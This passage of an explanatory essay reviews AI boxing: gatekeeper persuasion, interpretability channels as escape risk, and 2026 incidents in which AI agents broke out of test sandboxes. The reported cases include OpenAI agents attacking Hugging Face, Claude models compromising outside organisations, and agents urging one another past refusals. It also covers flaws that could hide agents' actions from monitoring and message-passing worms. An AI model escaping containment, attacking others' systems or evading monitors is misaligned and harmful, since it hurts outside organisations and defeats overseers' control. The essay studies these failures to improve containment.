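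The companion paper gives a less favourable assessment of tempting the AI with forbidden resources to see whether it takes them. This may expose a weak AI during development, but a superintelligence would recognise the trap. The paper concludes that such checks are too uncertain to rely on and that research on the AI's goals is likely to bring larger gains.

More people can also make a box safer, depending on what they are allowed to do. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recommends collective decisions and delays before important ones, but also warns that every additional reader is another person the AI might win over. If each of five readers has an independent 1% chance of giving in and any one of them can release the AI, the chance of release is about 4.9%. Requiring several approvals, as Guillotine does, reduces that chance, so it makes sense to have few readers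 and require many approvals.

Yudkowsky listed games with a committee of gatekeepers among the variants worth trying. In one, the AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. This would test whether the members protect one another or become suspicious.

Hackenburg's follow-up makes a delay look more promising, since most of the AI's effect on opinions was gone within months. But the researchers did not measure the effect after a day or a week, and most laboratories would not be willing to wait longer than that. A gatekeeper who keeps talking to the AI during the delay might also be persuaded again.

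### When looking inside becomes a risk

Interpretability tools examine an AI's internal workings and might show the people running a boxed AI what it is thinking. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* nevertheless claims that for a sufficiently capable AI, researchers should often remove these tools, and even remove some researchers.

The claim comes from a simple model in which a team trains an AI in a box, where it may try to escape. If it doesn't succeed, the team opens information channels to study it, then retrains it, shelves it or continues. The process ends when the AI escapes or the team deploys it. Because the AI can also use each channel to influence the people who read it, the team should open a channel only if the expected scientific benefit is greater than the added chance of escape multiplied by the harm an escape would do.

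Suppose an escape would do a million units of harm. A test that reports a single percentage might add a one-in-a-million chance of escape, for an expected harm of one unit. A tool that shows researchers thousands of pages about the AI's internals might add a one-in-10,000 chance, for an expected harm of 100 units, so researchers would have to learn 100 times as much from it for it to be equally worth using. The post recommends starting with automated tests that reveal a lot per bit of output, and inspecting the AI in more detail only if it passes them. With a weak AI, the risk is small and the team can open more channels.

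Any channel could in principle influence its reader, but how much depends on what the AI controls. An AI chooses the text of its answers but has less direct control over a measurement of its internal activity, although a very capable AI that understood the tool might arrange that activity to mislead or persuade the person studying it. The post gives no evidence that any AI can do this. It also acknowledges that counting bits is a rough method, because people judge the same information better when they have more time, and because an AI may be able to hide its intentions in some channels but not in others. If an AI can fake its answers but not its internals, inspecting the internals may be one of the safest channels, even if it produces a lot of data.

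The obvious reply is Chalmers's point that a box nobody may look into is useless. Under the model's own assumptions, competitive pressure or overconfident managers will probably get the AI deployed eventually, so closing a channel lowers the risk of an escape but raises the risk of deploying a dangerous AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is dangerous, and the company will deploy it unless a test shows a problem. An inspection that catches half of all dangerous AIs reduces the chance of deploying one to 25%, which would clearly justify adding two percentage points of escape risk. The post's advice is more convincing if the team can keep the AI boxed indefinitely, which it recommends until somebody learns how to align such systems.

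Commenters on the post disagreed more sharply about how much people can learn from testing an AI in a box. One compared a box to a wind tunnel, in which engineers can fail safely and improve a design until it works. Another answered that when a plane fails in a wind tunnel, it doesn't escape and crash somewhere else. John Wentworth argued that repeated testing helps only if people can detect the problems by watching the AI's behaviour. He would still use a box because it takes little effort, but he thinks that once a capable and hostile AI is running, the box hardly improves humanity's chances. Others thought that boxes would be much more useful for AI near the human level, just as passwords are useful even though the best hackers can get around them.

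The post also proposes a contest that would fix several faults of the 2002 games. A person playing the researcher gets a list of scientific questions and earns points for correct answers. To find the answers, the researcher can open any channels the box design allows, while a team of persuasion experts plays the AI and tries to escape through them. The researcher receives a large penalty if the AI escapes. The average score over many games would show how a design balances safety against usefulness, which a single win or loss can't do. Organisers could now replace the persuasion experts with a real AI and use random assignment like Hackenburg's, with some researchers facing an AI that only answers questions. The score would still depend on the size of the penalty, and no contest can make players as afraid of an escape as a real gatekeeper should be.

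## What real test environments have shown

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from several real test environments. According to the published accounts, none did so by talking a gatekeeper into releasing it. In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests in a contractor's environment. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

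### What failed

| Case | Did the owners mean to block the internet? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, July | Yes, apart from one internal service | A connection left open by design, unknown software flaws, slow response to warnings |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | Yes | A misconfiguration in the contractor's environment |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Yes | A configuration error, then the automatic shutdown |
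| UK AI Security Institute's test, disclosed in August | No | There was no isolation to fail |

OpenAI deliberately let its agents reach an internal package service from their sandbox because they had to install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested the sandbox, but that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the service.

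A faster response might still have prevented the break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The people who handled an outage of the package service on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about six weeks after the first sighting, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs the company missed.

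OpenAI also had an AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had the chance to improve the monitor after learning what to look for.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's models could reach the internet without escaping, because the contractor's environment was connected to it by mistake. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. The earliest incident happened in April, as Willison (2026) notes, but Anthropic found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of old test runs. Lampson had warned in 1973 that a leak, unlike a malfunction,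 generally leaves no sign.

Anthropic shares the blame for the incidents with its contractor. The company says its internal security did not contribute to them, but admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A working second layer might have made the contractor's mistake harmless.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, the response took five times as long as the rule allowed.

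The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. This is evidence of how the model behaves when it can reach other people's systems, which is a reason to want a box. But the model was not boxed in the strict sense, so the test does not measure whether a box would contain it.

### Where the accounts conflict

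OpenAI describes one flaw as "previously unknown", but Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July without patching an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. The two accounts can both be right because they concern different software. Green also dates the agents' first attempts to reach the internet to about April, whereas OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May.

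Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The company says its own investigation made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The difference matters for judging the box because, in Willison's version, OpenAI had not yet understood where its agents had been when it made the request.

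Sources also give different reasons for the September pause. The Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape of 20 September.

Anthropic first emphasized a misunderstanding with its contractor. In a later assessment, it conceded that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The open connection explains how Claude could reach real companies, but not why it attacked them.

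James Mickens, the Harvard computer scientist who co-designed Guillotine, says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the companies' accounts are plausible but the public can't fully verify them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the alarm on 19 July, so most of what we know about the human failures comes from OpenAI.

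### Comparing the sandboxes with the definitions

None of the three environments met the common definition of a box, because the AI affected outside systems without going through a human contact. All three met Barrett and Baum's definition, because no agent gained the means to dominate the world, but that is a low bar for a sandbox.

The 2016 engineering requirements for AI containers are more informative. OpenAI's July tests broke the rules against unknown outputs and against exchanging information between separate experiments. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The September run broke the requirement for a working automatic shutdown.

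The reliability of logs was also in doubt. In a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

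The agents did use persuasion, but on one another. One OpenAI agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Some other agents refused to take part. Box designs mostly guard against persuasion of a human gatekeeper, but an agent that obeys messages from strangers is also a weak point if it can receive them.

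### What a failed sandbox can show

These systems' failures show that a sandbox can be insecure even after its owners have tested it and no one has found a hole. They don't refute the claim that a strict box could hold an AI of this strength, because none of these systems ran under encryption or on a computer cut off from every network.

It is less clear how capable an AI has to be to escape. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thought that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped if someone had built the right tools around it. He thought the July incident was surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester concluded that such machines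 have too many places to attack.

These views point to different remedies. Developers can apply known precautions if carelessness was the main cause, but they need stronger designs if modern agents can find new flaws in competent work. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* accepts part of each view, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

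OpenAI's later tests support this mixed view. After the September incident, it built an offline training environment and set teams of agents to break out of it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. The company fixed these flaws before resuming training, but nobody can tell from them how many others the agents missed.

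The tests also gave agents unusually strong reasons to look for a way out. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the attack. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution. This takes little effort and should reduce escape attempts, but it doesn't make the sandbox stronger.

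A sandbox can also look secure because the AI inside rarely tries to escape. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Such a drop in attempts would make a weak sandbox appear far more secure, even though the sandbox itself had not changed.

### The boxes nobody writes about

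Companies and newspapers have more reason to publish a break-in than an uneventful test, so the published cases overstate how often boxes fail. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox boundary to forbidden outside systems. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This evidence is useful but fairly weak, because Anthropic was checking its own work with automated monitors.

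Anthropic reported that its three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company should expect about four in every 100,000 similar runs to lead to similar incidents. The models in the six runs already had internet access, so this rate doesn't measure how often a sealed sandbox fails. The six runs also weren't independent, since four of them affected the same organisation.

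Some failures never become public either. Mickens points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have said nothing. Both companies took weeks or months to notice their own incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. We can't estimate how often sandboxes hold, because many successes are unpublished and an unknown number of failures are undiscovered.

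### Green's assessment

Green, who says he mostly referees other people's arguments about AI, doubts that better sandboxes would be enough. He worries about what passes through the connections that useful agents need. The July agents ran in separate sandboxes but left one another instructions in shared storage, which changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines the same thing happening among personal AI assistants through email, Slack and shared documents.

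A worm is an attack that copies itself from one machine to the next. Among AI agents, a worm would be a message that hijacks an agent and makes it pass the message on. OpenAI researchers have published evidence that models will spread such messages, although Green says nobody has yet seen this happen outside tests.

This is a strong objection to boxing each agent separately and treating the whole group as boxed, but isolation doesn't have to be perfect. If each hijacked agent passes the message to 1.5 others on average, one infection leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round, whereas at an average of 0.5 the outbreak soon dies out. Restricting which agents can read one another's messages could therefore stop a worm even if some messages still got through.

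Developers are nevertheless giving agents more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that failures have become less likely and that holding agents back now means giving up more, but it acknowledges that a failure could do more damage. If failures become ten times rarer but 100 times as harmful, the expected harm still grows tenfold.

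### What containment has cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, and Nolan (2026) put its length at two weeks. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company mentions "significant cost and delays" but gives no amount.

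Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also stopped training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic decided in April to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so that move was not a response to the July incidents.

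OpenAI's fixes did not prevent the September escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes them as insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, without internet access.

The two-week pause and the 11-day pause after the escape total 25 days. If computing power grows fivefold a year, stopping all training for that long would set a developer back about as much as a 12% overhead on all its computing, but the real pauses covered only some of the training. This estimate leaves out staff time, the longer hold on the largest run and legal trouble, such as the Alabama attorney general's investigation. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* notes that nobody knows what preventing the July incident would have cost. We therefore can't say how much, if anything, OpenAI saved by not preventing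 it.

### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI proposed that safety cases covering containment should come before further frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument before training, not just before deployment, which makes sense because the model that escaped in September was still in training.

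A safety case might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had already tested its sandbox, so a safety case written in June could have cited those tests and still missed the unknown flaws. It might have helped more with the human failures, if reviewers had asked who receives warnings, who can stop a run and when somebody last tested the shutdown.

By November OpenAI had applied part of this idea to its own research. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives each task an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from the service before it produces an answer. If someone stops the task, the service refuses permission and the model stops responding within 35 seconds.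 If the service fails, frontier research models stop until it recovers.

If this had worked in September, it could have cut the two and a half hours after the alert to under a minute, provided that someone, or the monitor, had decided at once to stop the run. The 35 seconds start at that decision and don't include the time needed to notice an escape, which was up to 15 minutes in September and about three months in Anthropic's earliest incident.
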